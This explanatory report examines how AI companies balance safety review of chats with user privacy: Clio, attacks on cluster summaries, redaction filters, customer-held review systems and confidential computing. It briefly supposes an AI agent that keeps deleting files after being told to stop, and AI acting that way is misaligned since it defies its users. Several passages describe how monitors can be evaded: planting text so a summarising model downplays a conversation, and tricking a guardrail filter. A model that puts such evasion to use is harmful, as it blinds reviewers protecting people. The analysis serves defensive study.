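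People also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors mostly came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A summary of Daniel's conversation with this fault would mention the badge but not the novel.

The privacy test used 5,000 conversations. An automated checker judged that about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the individual summaries contained private information. None of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below. A score of 3 means that a text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which is acceptable under Clio's standard. The checker was itself a model, though it had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 prepared examples.

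These tests used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones probably summarise better. But one of Clio's limits doesn't depend on the model. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If Daniel is planning an attack and nobody else is, Clio's minimum group size will hide him.

### When a pattern leads back to an account

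Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* repeats this and adds that only a small number of authorised staff may see those results. The privacy figures above therefore don't apply to safety runs.

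In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules. Authorised staff examined the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together to produce spam, and banned them. Before the 2024 American elections, staff reviewed clusters about politics and voting, ran Clio again on those that worried them, and read a limited number of conversations. Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

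Group-level review can also spare people from having their conversations read. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the company's safety classifiers had been flagging job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés, because résumés are full of personal information. The classifiers also flagged Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. An analyst who sees either pattern can have the classifier corrected, which may remove thousands of false flags without anyone reading the conversations.

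Clio also showed that the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. In a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, they flagged 60% of the conversations, so a reviewer working through flags one at a time would never see the other 40%.

A cluster's title can overstate the harm in its conversations, so it isn't a finding about the people in it. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and, in a 2026 pilot, used it to run studies for three outside research groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns these groups that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The prompt used to generate the descriptions slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice".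 If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none.

Anthropic had the outside researchers rehearse on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The researchers had no way to check for such errors, which Anthropic acknowledges are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. A reviewer who sees only summaries also can't check them against the conversations.

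### Attacks on Clio, and a version with a formal guarantee

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could learn one person's secret from the published descriptions. They ran their own copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with 100 invented medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the collection, and wanted to learn the patient's disease.

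The results depended heavily on which models Clio used. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker could name a disease in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Claude models, he could name one in only 17% of cases, but he was right every time. Larger collections of chats gave more protection. With five known symptoms and 100,000 chats, the share of cases where he could name a disease fell to 2% with Claude models.

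Across the four model families tested, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a patient's disease, and the automated privacy checker rated none of them a privacy violation. It gave more than half a perfect 5. Its rationale was that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common facts, but facts that are common separately were not common in combination.

Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. The attacker wouldn't know when Anthropic was collecting conversations or what the researchers were asking, and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's clusters and identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit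 didn't cover an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know the study design. Anthropic is probably right that few people would bother, but the cost of producing a million conversations keeps falling, which weakens an argument based on effort.

The more worrying result for safety review comes from an earlier step, before any attack. Annamalai and colleagues found that Claude's summaries of individual chats often included identifying details it had been instructed to omit. Of the 100 summaries, 49 contained the patient's disease and 53 contained the patient's gender. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 1.5%, because Anthropic tested ordinary conversations and accepted details that fit several thousand people. But a reviewer can still learn a great deal from an automated summary if she happens to know the person it describes.

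*Urania* (2025) presents a version of Clio with differential privacy. A language model extracts keywords, then differentially private methods form the clusters and count the keywords, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model following instructions. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked it at ε = 25, the attacker guessed correctly 48% of the time against Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. That setting gives almost no formal protection, because it allows one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The added noise makes the descriptions less useful, and the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone who writes every day.

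Other companies have similar tools. Annamalai and colleagues, who did not test these tools, report that OpenAI sorts filtered chats into preset categories and publishes only totals covering at least 100 users, while Microsoft and Google remove personal details before summarising the chats.

### What redaction removes

A redacted excerpt keeps the user's own words but masks the parts that identify people. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model for finding those parts, small enough to run on a laptop. In a single pass, it labels eight kinds of personal information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then mask whatever it labels.

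For a filter, recall and precision measure how well it detects personal details rather than harmful conversations. On a standard set of artificial texts, Privacy Filter had 98% recall and 94% precision, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 96%. F1 rose to 97.4% after OpenAI corrected mistakes in the test's labels.

A filter with 98% recall can still miss personal details in many long conversations. If a chat contains 20 personal details and the filter has a 98% chance of catching each one, it catches all 20 only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), so about one such chat in three would reach the reviewer with at least one detail visible. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster.

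Real messages also differ from test sentences, and may lack the nearby hints that a privacy filter relies on. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, but 32% when there was no hint. For addresses, it found 41% with a hint and 21% without. The filter could easily miss the address of someone who answers a question by typing only a street and a house number.

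Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter's public version on 32 sets of text. It did well on emails and phone numbers, which have a regular form, and badly on names and addresses, with average F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.49. On artificial medical questions, it found 82% of the personal details, but only 32% of what it masked counted as personal. Precision was low partly because the test's labels cover only the person asking, not others mentioned in the text. Even so, a reviewer would find many harmless words masked.

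Results for other languages conflict. Uppala found that the filter almost completely failed to recognise people's names in Ukrainian and Persian on a general name-finding test, with F1 scores of 0.03 and 0.04. De Bourcy and colleagues measured recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic, but they used artificial sentences written to contain private details. A company that reviews chats in these languages would have to test the filter on its own material.

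Larger models have trouble with this task too. *REDACT* (2026) tested several detectors on invented records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal information, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.636. Training on the right kind of text seems to help more than size. De Bourcy and colleagues raised Privacy Filter's F1 on medical and legal questions from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it further on a tenth of the available examples. OpenAI uses a retrained version internally, so outside tests of the public version may understate how well the internal one performs.

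OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. By design, it often keeps context that isn't closely tied to one person. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter can also mask too much, removing context a reviewer needs.

### Project Lily

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published in September, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors didn't see usernames, but they sometimes read whole conversations. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through, and leaked prompts showed that they had.

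Project Lily's readers were reviewing quality, so they had no flag to investigate and no reason to know who anyone was. Redaction should be easiest in this setting, because the contractor only has to judge whether ChatGPT replied well. It is harder in safety review, where the details that need hiding may be the ones that matter. OpenAI uses Privacy Filter in some internal work, but that doesn't establish that the Lily prompts passed through it, so the report isn't a test of that model.

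Meta has described a similar approach to OpenAI's. After reports that its contractors had seen personal details in AI chats, Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may view some personal information.

### Why hiding identity can cost accuracy

According to one argument, no filter can completely solve the problem seen in Project Lily, because reviewers judge intent from context, and context identifies people. A company that hides who people are would therefore also have to hide some of what its reviewers need, and they would make more mistakes. The steps of this argument are not equally strong, so each deserves a separate look.

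Reviewers judge intent from context, as Daniel's badge question showed. Some flags need little context, such as an image that matches a known illegal file, but few flags for violence or suicide are like that.

Evidence that context identifies people has become much stronger since AI agents became able to search the web. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists discussed published work. For six of these, an AI agent found the publication, in some cases a single-author thesis. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

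*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 of them (9.9%). These candidates were unverified, and repeated runs can give different names, so the true share of identified people may be much lower. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) ran agents on 33 of the scientists and on profiles built from Reddit and Hacker News posts. It concluded that the threat is real but left the success rate for the interviews uncertain.

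These results overstate the danger for someone like Daniel in one respect. Scientists publish papers, and the interviewer had asked them to describe their projects in detail, while a man who has lost an office job may have nothing online that matches what he typed. Even so, Li identified only about 5% of all the scientists.

They also understate it because a reader who knows Daniel doesn't need a search engine to identify him. The reviewer who went to school with him would recognise him from the lost job, the dead mother and the unfinished thriller, even with every name blacked out. A workstation without web access prevents searches, but it wouldn't stop her from recognising him from memory.

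The last step, that hiding identity must make review less accurate, is the weakest, because much of what identifies people has no bearing on intent. A reviewer can't judge whether Daniel is dangerous from his phone number, email address or surname, so masking them hardly affects accuracy. Confidentiality and accuracy conflict over a smaller set of details that both identify him and bear on his intent, such as the employer who dismissed him and the building he asked about.

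Some of that conflict comes from crude masking. In OpenAI's example of a filtered email, the names of the sender and recipient both become [PRIVATE_PERSON]. In Daniel's chats, the same label could cover the real manager, the villain of the novel and Daniel himself, so a reviewer could not tell whether the man Daniel threatens is real. With numbered labels, a reviewer who saw PERSON 2 in both the complaint about the dismissal and the question about the front desk could connect the two without learning the name.

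Masking dates causes similar trouble. The email example also masks a product launch date, but in a threat the date may be the most important word. A filter could replace "Friday the 12th" with "in two days", which tells the reviewer how urgent the case is and hides little beyond the exact date. An office address could become "the user's former workplace". These substitutions require software that understands the conversation. A wrong substitution would also be harder to notice than a black bar, because it reads like an ordinary sentence.

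Better masking therefore reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. A reviewer who has to check whether the story's layout matches the real office needs to see the layout. If Daniel is the only person the company dismissed that month, "recently dismissed" identifies him to anyone who works there.

### Can reviewers dismiss most flags early?

Even if some cases need every detail, differential disclosure is still useful because most flags are false, and a reviewer can dismiss many of them without reading the full transcript. For example, a reviewer can tell that a list of sword attacks belongs to a game without knowing who wrote it. In the earlier example, with 10,089 flags and 90 real cases, a company that resolved 8,000 of the false flags from summaries would open about 2,000 conversations in full instead of about 10,000.

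The reply is right about the easy cases, but software can often dismiss those too. If an automated second check has already removed the sword attacks and the résumés, the flags that reach a person will mostly resemble Daniel's. The reviewer could then dismiss a much smaller share of them from a summary than the share of easy cases among all flags would suggest.

Summaries also introduce errors. If a summary includes a threat but omits that it came from a novel the user was writing, the reviewer escalates a harmless case and reads more about his life than she needed to. She also dismisses a real case if the summary leaves out the threat, and nobody looks at it again.

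A flagged user can also influence the summary. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues worked because text in a conversation could change what the summarising model wrote. A user who expects a review could try the same thing to make the conversation look dull. Category and severity scores from a separate classifier offer some protection, because a mild summary with a high severity score gives the reviewer a reason to read further.

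Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by asking people whether a summary matched its conversation. That doesn't establish whether a reviewer would make the same decision from either one, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a fact that would have changed the reviewer's decision. To test this directly, researchers could give one group of reviewers the summaries, a second group the redacted excerpts and a third the full transcripts of the same flagged conversations, then compare their decisions with what investigators eventually concluded.

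A company can run a smaller version of this test continuously by having a second reviewer read the full transcripts for a random sample of the flags that the first reviewer dismissed after reading only summaries. If reviewers dismiss 8,000 flags, a 1% sample means opening 80 more conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Those 80 people lose some privacy so that the company can check whether reviewers miss real cases when they read only summaries. But a sample that small will probably miss a rare error. If ten of the 8,000 dismissed flags were real cases, there is about a 90% chance that the sample would include none of them.

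## When provider staff cannot read the content at all

A company that shows its reviewers only summaries can still let them open the full conversation when a case requires it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system for business customers in which the provider's staff cannot do this. Software still searches the traffic for misuse, but the customer's own staff read what it finds.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule prompted two announcements. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had told the company that they found it hard to use models on those terms. On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes PSP as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most advanced models. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed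 with more than 100 customers.

### What each side wants

The providers' case rests on misuse that no single message reveals, such as the best-of-N jailbreaking described earlier. Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI's safety software checks each interaction separately and misses such patterns. It can also miss some of the model's own faults. If an AI agent keeps deleting files after the user has told it to stop, the latest deletion looks normal when checked without that instruction. Anthropic also cites the theft of customers' login credentials, which is hard to detect without a record of how the real owner behaves.

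In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in August about who should hold the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

Customers told Anthropic that they valued having a person check flags, but many needed that person to be one of their own employees. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information and drug-safety reports, and these customers already have staff with the right training and clearance. If they let another company store such material, they must also notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

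The customers' argument is about accuracy as well as secrecy. A bank's security analyst can find out in five minutes whether a suspicious script belongs to an approved test, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. The argument is weaker on motive, because an employee cleared to read a flag may still have reasons to ignore it.

### What customers could use by December

PSP had got furthest. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide for business buyers by the consultancy Convective, OpenAI began releasing PSP to API customers in phases on September 22. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with PSP among its data controls. OpenAI also published the technical white paper it had promised for September. Its documentation refers customers to an appendix of the paper, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to the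 paper.

It is less clear how many customers had EFS. Anthropic aimed to make it broadly available in the fall, but only to eligible organisations. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that submitting the request form does not guarantee access. On November 26, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) still described the phased release as upcoming.

OpenAI has a third system, Private Inference, which hides prompts and responses from its staff while the model processes them. OpenAI introduced the idea at its developer conference on September 29 and began a pilot with a small group of business customers on November 25. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists the system as an alpha, an early test version, and has given no date for general release.

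### Following one flag through each system

Suppose a law firm is defending a man accused of breaking into a company's network. Over two weeks, its staff ask a model how the break-in worked, how the intruder could have hidden it, and which traces he would have left. Software might reasonably flag these questions as possible planning for an attack by somebody at the firm.

With PSP, the flag takes this path:

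1. A safety classifier scores each prompt and response as it passes through.
2. If the classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text and writes it to the law firm's own cloud storage, where it expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is, but no copy of it.
3. Automated software examines related interactions together and looks for a pattern.
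4. If it finds one, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short automated notice that gives the type and severity of the suspected misuse without the conversation itself.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The firm investigates using its own records and can choose to show some of them to OpenAI.

The storage rules described in Convective may leave a gap at the second step. If the system stores only referred and sampled interactions, it may keep too few messages to connect a patient attacker's harmless-looking requests. Suppose the attack takes ten such messages, the classifier refers none of them, and the system samples 5% of traffic. Software needs at least two of the ten to detect any pattern, and the chance of storing two or more is only about 9%. Sampling 50% would raise that chance to about 99%, but the firm would then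 store half of its traffic. These rates are invented, and a classifier that refers even faintly suspicious messages would do better.

In EFS, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The rolling window suggests that the software keeps more than flags and samples.

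| | PSP with ZDR | EFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the text is stored | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft cloud storage | The customer's Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud storage, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock a record | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the software analyses | Patterns across related interactions | A rolling window of traffic across sessions and accounts |
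| Who receives the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

EFS has three parts: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Customers opt in to each one separately, so a company could truthfully say it uses EFS while Anthropic's staff could still review its flagged conversations. Anthropic promises that no review by its employees is "required", which is weaker than saying that none is possible. An industry group quoted in the announcement helped define the conditions under which a person may look, but the announcement doesn't list them.

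OpenAI can bring back human review for severe risks. It can also move a customer from ZDR to Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off") for particular models. OpenAI then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. It excludes those logs from human review unless the law requires review, but it doesn't promise on its data-controls page that the customer will hold the encryption keys. So a customer's protection from human review depends partly on a contract term that OpenAI can withdraw.

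OpenAI's exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse also applies under PSP and Private Retention, because US law requires the company to report such material. The exception covers images, so a typed description of abuse would produce only a safety signal.

### What a customer-held key does

Customer-held keys usually work through envelope encryption. The system encrypts each record, or small batch of records, with a new random key. It then encrypts that key with a master key, which stays in a key-management service the customer controls, and stores the encrypted record and encrypted key together. To read the record, software must request decryption of the record's key from the customer's service. The customer can log these requests, limit them to certain programs, or refuse them all.

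A thief or a curious OpenAI employee who copied the stored file would get only scrambled text, and so would a court that ordered the provider to hand over the stored records. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that sealed processing similarly prevents anyone from obtaining users' queries by subpoenaing the provider. But a court can still order the customer to unlock its records, and a business that used to keep nothing may now hold 30 days of them.

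The key doesn't protect text while software is using it. To find a pattern across two weeks of questions, OpenAI's software has to decrypt the records and hold the readable text in a computer's memory. Anybody with full control of that computer could, in principle, copy the memory. Prompts are exposed in the same way when the model processes them to produce an answer. Confidential computing addresses this weakness.

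### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Ordinarily, whoever runs a server can inspect everything on it. With confidential computing, the processor creates a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, encrypts its memory, and blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and the machine's administrators from reading it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make chips with this feature.

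A customer thousands of miles away still needs some way to know that the seal exists, since a dishonest provider could simply claim to have it. Remote attestation supplies the evidence, typically in these steps:

1. The provider publishes the program that will run inside the sealed area, along with its fingerprint, which is a hash like those in the access logs described earlier.
2. When the sealed area starts, the chip computes the fingerprint of the program it has actually loaded.
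3. The customer's software sends a random number. The chip returns a certificate containing the fingerprint, the random number and a public encryption key, all signed with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old certificate.
4. The customer's software checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the two fingerprints match.
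5. It encrypts the prompt with the public key, and only the program inside the sealed area can decrypt it.

OpenAI's Private Inference takes this approach by keeping prompts and responses encrypted outside what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments, which outsiders can check. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali uses this technology to dispute the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into user data. If safety software also runs inside these environments, it can read everything there and send out only a category and a severity.

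Attestation identifies the program, but somebody still has to judge whether the program is trustworthy. A program that emailed every prompt to OpenAI's staff could pass the fingerprint check, as long as OpenAI had published it. Jin (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves to users that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. Jin warns that a malicious developer can still trick the filter into approving a harmful answer, which would then carry a genuine proof.

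Smaller companies already sell sealed inference, and in November 2026 several of them had serious failures. Miller describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anybody used them. Phala, one of the companies implicated, runs models only in trusted execution environments, but its breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attackers also needed outside access, which they got through Phala's monitoring dashboard.

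At another provider, NEAR AI, the sealed area worked as designed, but the program inside had a flaw. An administrative function of SGLang, the open-source software NEAR AI uses to serve its models, had no password. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker reached such a function through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, and ran malicious code. Volunteer auditors had reported the missing password in August but hadn't found the rest of the attack route.

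A researcher also found a weakness in the encryption offered by Venice, a company that resells sealed inference from such providers. The key that protects the answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, where an insider at Venice could replace it with their own. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this. Apart from a 2025 audit of a shared component, Miller knows of no professional audit of the software these companies use.

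OpenAI can afford far better audits than these companies, and none of the failures involved its system. But Private Inference also depends on correct configuration and sound code inside the sealed environment, and few customers can check either themselves. A hospital that uses it will in practice rely on whichever outsiders have examined the code.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Suppose the law firm is a front, and its owners are planning to break into networks. Its "own cleared staff" are then the attackers, and they receive the full alert. They learn from it that the software has detected their activity, and roughly what it detected.

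With PSP, OpenAI at least receives the category and severity and can close the account. But a raw count of signals would mislead it. Suppose an honest bank sends a million interactions a month and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, producing 100 signals, while the front sends 2,000 interactions and produces 40. The bank has more signals, but its rate is 0.1 per thousand interactions and the front's is 20. OpenAI can calculate these rates from the signals and the volume of traffic without reading any of the content.

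An honest company that businesses hire to test their defences might also produce 20 signals per thousand, because its work is breaking into networks. OpenAI could not tell it apart from the front using the signals alone, and would have to use other knowledge, such as who owns the company, how long it has existed and whether its clients confirm the work. Checking new customers before they get access therefore matters much more when nobody at the provider can read what they do afterwards.

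Evidence is also less secure when a suspect holds it. OpenAI forbids customers to delete the encrypted records early, but a criminal who controls the storage can still delete them or withdraw the key. OpenAI could see from the index that a record had disappeared, which is itself suspicious, but could not recover the text from it. OpenAI must also notify a customer in writing before using its power to bring back human review, which honest customers deserve but which will probably prompt dishonest ones to leave.

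### When somebody steals the customer's credentials

Customer review works best when the customer is a victim. If an attacker steals a hospital's access key and starts writing malicious software with it, the hospital wants to know at once. Anthropic's staff would see only strange requests from a hospital, but the hospital's staff can check within minutes whether the engineer assigned that key was at work, and then cancel it.

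This depends on someone at the hospital being available to review alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. A large bank already has people on duty all night, but a regional clinic may not look at its alerts until Monday. The provider could reduce this risk by automatically suspending a key after a severe signal, though false alarms would sometimes cut off a clinic.

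Thieves often steal API keys from many companies, and each victim sees only its own part of the attack. If 40 customers receive the same kind of alert on the same night, OpenAI can see the coincidence in its safety signals, but its staff can't compare the texts to see whether one person wrote them all. Both companies say they want to detect misuse spread across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' content. Those customers may each hold a separate encryption key and may not want their records analysed together.

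A thief who gets an administrator's login rather than a single key may also be able to read and dismiss the alerts. The customer should therefore send alerts to people and systems that the AI account's administrators do not control.

### When the software is wrong

Suppose the law firm is honest, and the software flags its defence work as a planned cyberattack. A partner reads the full alert, recognises the case, and closes the flag. Nobody outside the firm has read anything, which is the best outcome for a false alarm under any design in this report.

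But OpenAI still has a record of a severe signal. It can ask the firm for an explanation, but the firm can answer only with papers that it must keep secret. OpenAI lets customers share material voluntarily to appeal or clarify, which doesn't help a customer who isn't free to share. The firm could offer a statement from a partner or ask a court-appointed expert to review the papers. OpenAI would then have to decide how much to trust the statement or the review.

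A customer who can share the records also chooses which ones to share, so the front company could show OpenAI a harmless exchange and claim that it triggered the alert. To prevent this, the provider could keep a hash of each record when the system writes it to the customer's storage. The hash would be computed from the text and a long random number, so that staff could not identify a short message by testing guesses. If the customer later submits an altered transcript, its hash won't match. The provider could also use the hashes of neighbouring records to check whether the customer had left any out, without learning what they contained.

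The provider also has trouble improving its detector. Anthropic's staff caught the false flags on résumés by examining groups of conversations. If the staff see only "privacy violation, medium severity" several thousand times, they cannot tell whether the flags came from résumés or from stalkers. Customers could send back a verdict on each alert without sharing the text, but a guilty customer would report a false alarm just as a wrongly flagged one would, so the provider couldn't treat the verdicts as reliable labels.

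Missed cases are harder still, because there is no alert for a customer to report. A provider can test its software on invented attacks and on conversations that customers agree to share, but neither fully represents what real attackers do in private. Gogia argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigating to customers rather than removing it, and privacy-preserving detection gives them no complete record to investigate with.

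### When the user is one person

Daniel might have written about the badge from his work account a week before losing his job. If his employer used one of these systems, and the software also looked for planned violence, the full alert would go to the employer's security team. They know the building, can ask Mark Ellis whether anything has happened, and could deactivate Daniel's badge that afternoon. They are also the people Daniel would least want reading his novel and his remarks about his wife.

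Customer review keeps a company's secrets in-house but can expose an employee's secrets to the employer. A stranger at OpenAI who is bound to confidentiality and has no power over Daniel's career might intrude on him less than his employer would. An employer that accepts the alerts should set its own tiers of access and keep the flagged employee's manager out of the review.

Daniel would not have these protections on his personal account, because PSP does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A two-person counselling practice might struggle to set this up, since ZDR with PSP requires customers to configure their own cloud storage and meet other technical conditions.

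Some consumer products already use technology that hides text from the provider. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles demanding AI tasks for Apple devices, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that Meta is now bringing the same system to its AI glasses. The OpenAI employee who leads the Private Inference work has called the pilot a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone".

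When the customer is a private person, however, having the customer investigate means that Daniel receives the full alert about himself. If he really is writing a novel, he will be puzzled or annoyed. If he is planning an attack, he will know to write more carefully, and Ellis will be no safer. Likewise, a person at risk of suicide would be the only human to see the warning.

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), argued that AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive that people ever have, and said that OpenAI was building features to keep data private even from its employees. He made an exception for the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, which automated systems could still send to a person for review. A consumer product with such features would therefore need a rule for when staff may read a conversation.

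### Apple's threshold design

Apple proposed such a rule in August 2021. It planned to look for known child abuse images among the photos that American users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Human review would become possible only after an account had about 30 matches.

The user's phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash, which was designed to give the same result for resized or compressed copies. The phone would check the fingerprint against an encrypted list of known images, using a method that hid the result from the phone. It would then upload each photo with an encrypted package containing a low-resolution copy. Each package from a matching photo would also give Apple one share of the secret key for that account's packages.

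Apple could rebuild the key only with enough shares. The idea is easiest to see with a threshold of two. Draw a random straight line on a graph, let the secret S be the height at which it crosses the vertical axis, and hand out other points on the line as shares. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points fix the line and therefore S. For a threshold of t, the system uses a longer formula with random coefficients:

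f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Any t points determine the formula and reveal S, while t − 1 points leave every value of S equally possible. Real systems do the arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Apple's staff could open no packages until there were 30 matches, and then only those belonging to matching photos. Apple would then run a second, different fingerprint check, and a person would look at the low-resolution copies before Apple closed the account and reported it.

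The threshold made false accusations very unlikely. Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million photos, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it set the threshold. At that rate, someone with a million innocent photos would have about a 63% chance of at least one false match. If errors are independent, the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 is below one in 10³². Apple claimed only that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

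Critics showed that errors need not be independent. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Somebody could in theory send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures made to trigger matches. Apple's second check and its human reviewers were a reasonable defence against this.

The stronger objection was that users could not see which images the fingerprints stood for, and a government could order Apple to add a protest poster or a banned cartoon to the list. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that software which searches people's own devices is dangerous whatever its first target, because governments can widen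 the search later. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton, who had built a similar system, warned that others could easily repurpose it. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

Apple's threshold would work badly for conversations. It depended on a false-match rate near one in a million, while the invented detector in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Someone who has 3,000 harmless conversations a year with a chatbot would collect about 30 false flags, enough to open the account. A crime novelist would reach that number within months. But someone who describes a harmful plan only once, the night before carrying it out, would never reach it. A severity score could replace the count, so that one very serious message would open the account, but that decision would then depend entirely on the classifier that produced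 the score.

The critics' objection to the list applies to safety signals too. With 20 categories and four levels of severity, a signal can take 80 values and so carries at most about 6.3 bits of information, far less than a conversation contains. But the provider writes the list of categories. If it added "mentions a planned merger" or "criticises the government", an equally short signal would show whether each conversation the software reads does so. A provider could publish the list and build it into the attested program, so that customers would notice an unannounced addition when the fingerprint changed, though consumers would need somebody to check for them.

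## What crisis lines promise callers, and when they break confidence

Crisis lines faced this conflict decades before AI companies did. They promise confidentiality to people in distress, some of whom say they are about to kill themselves. The caller may die if the line does nothing, but sending the police may deter other people from calling.

Many of the lines' rules depend on imminent risk, a danger of death or serious injury close enough to justify acting at once. The most drastic response is active rescue, in which a line sends emergency services to someone without their consent. Few people object to sending an ambulance when the caller wants one, but the lines disagree about what to do when the caller refuses.

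### One caller, three lines

Suppose Ruth, who is 40, contacts a crisis line and lucidly explains that she has just done something that may kill her. She wants to talk but does not want an ambulance.

In the United States, Ruth would probably dial 988. The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent centres. The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it in consultation with SAMHSA, a federal health agency. The Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires the counsellor to seek Ruth's cooperation and use the least invasive intervention that can keep her safe. For instance, she might agree to let a friend drive her to hospital. If she keeps refusing and the alternatives fail, the counsellor must, as a last resort, send emergency services without her consent.

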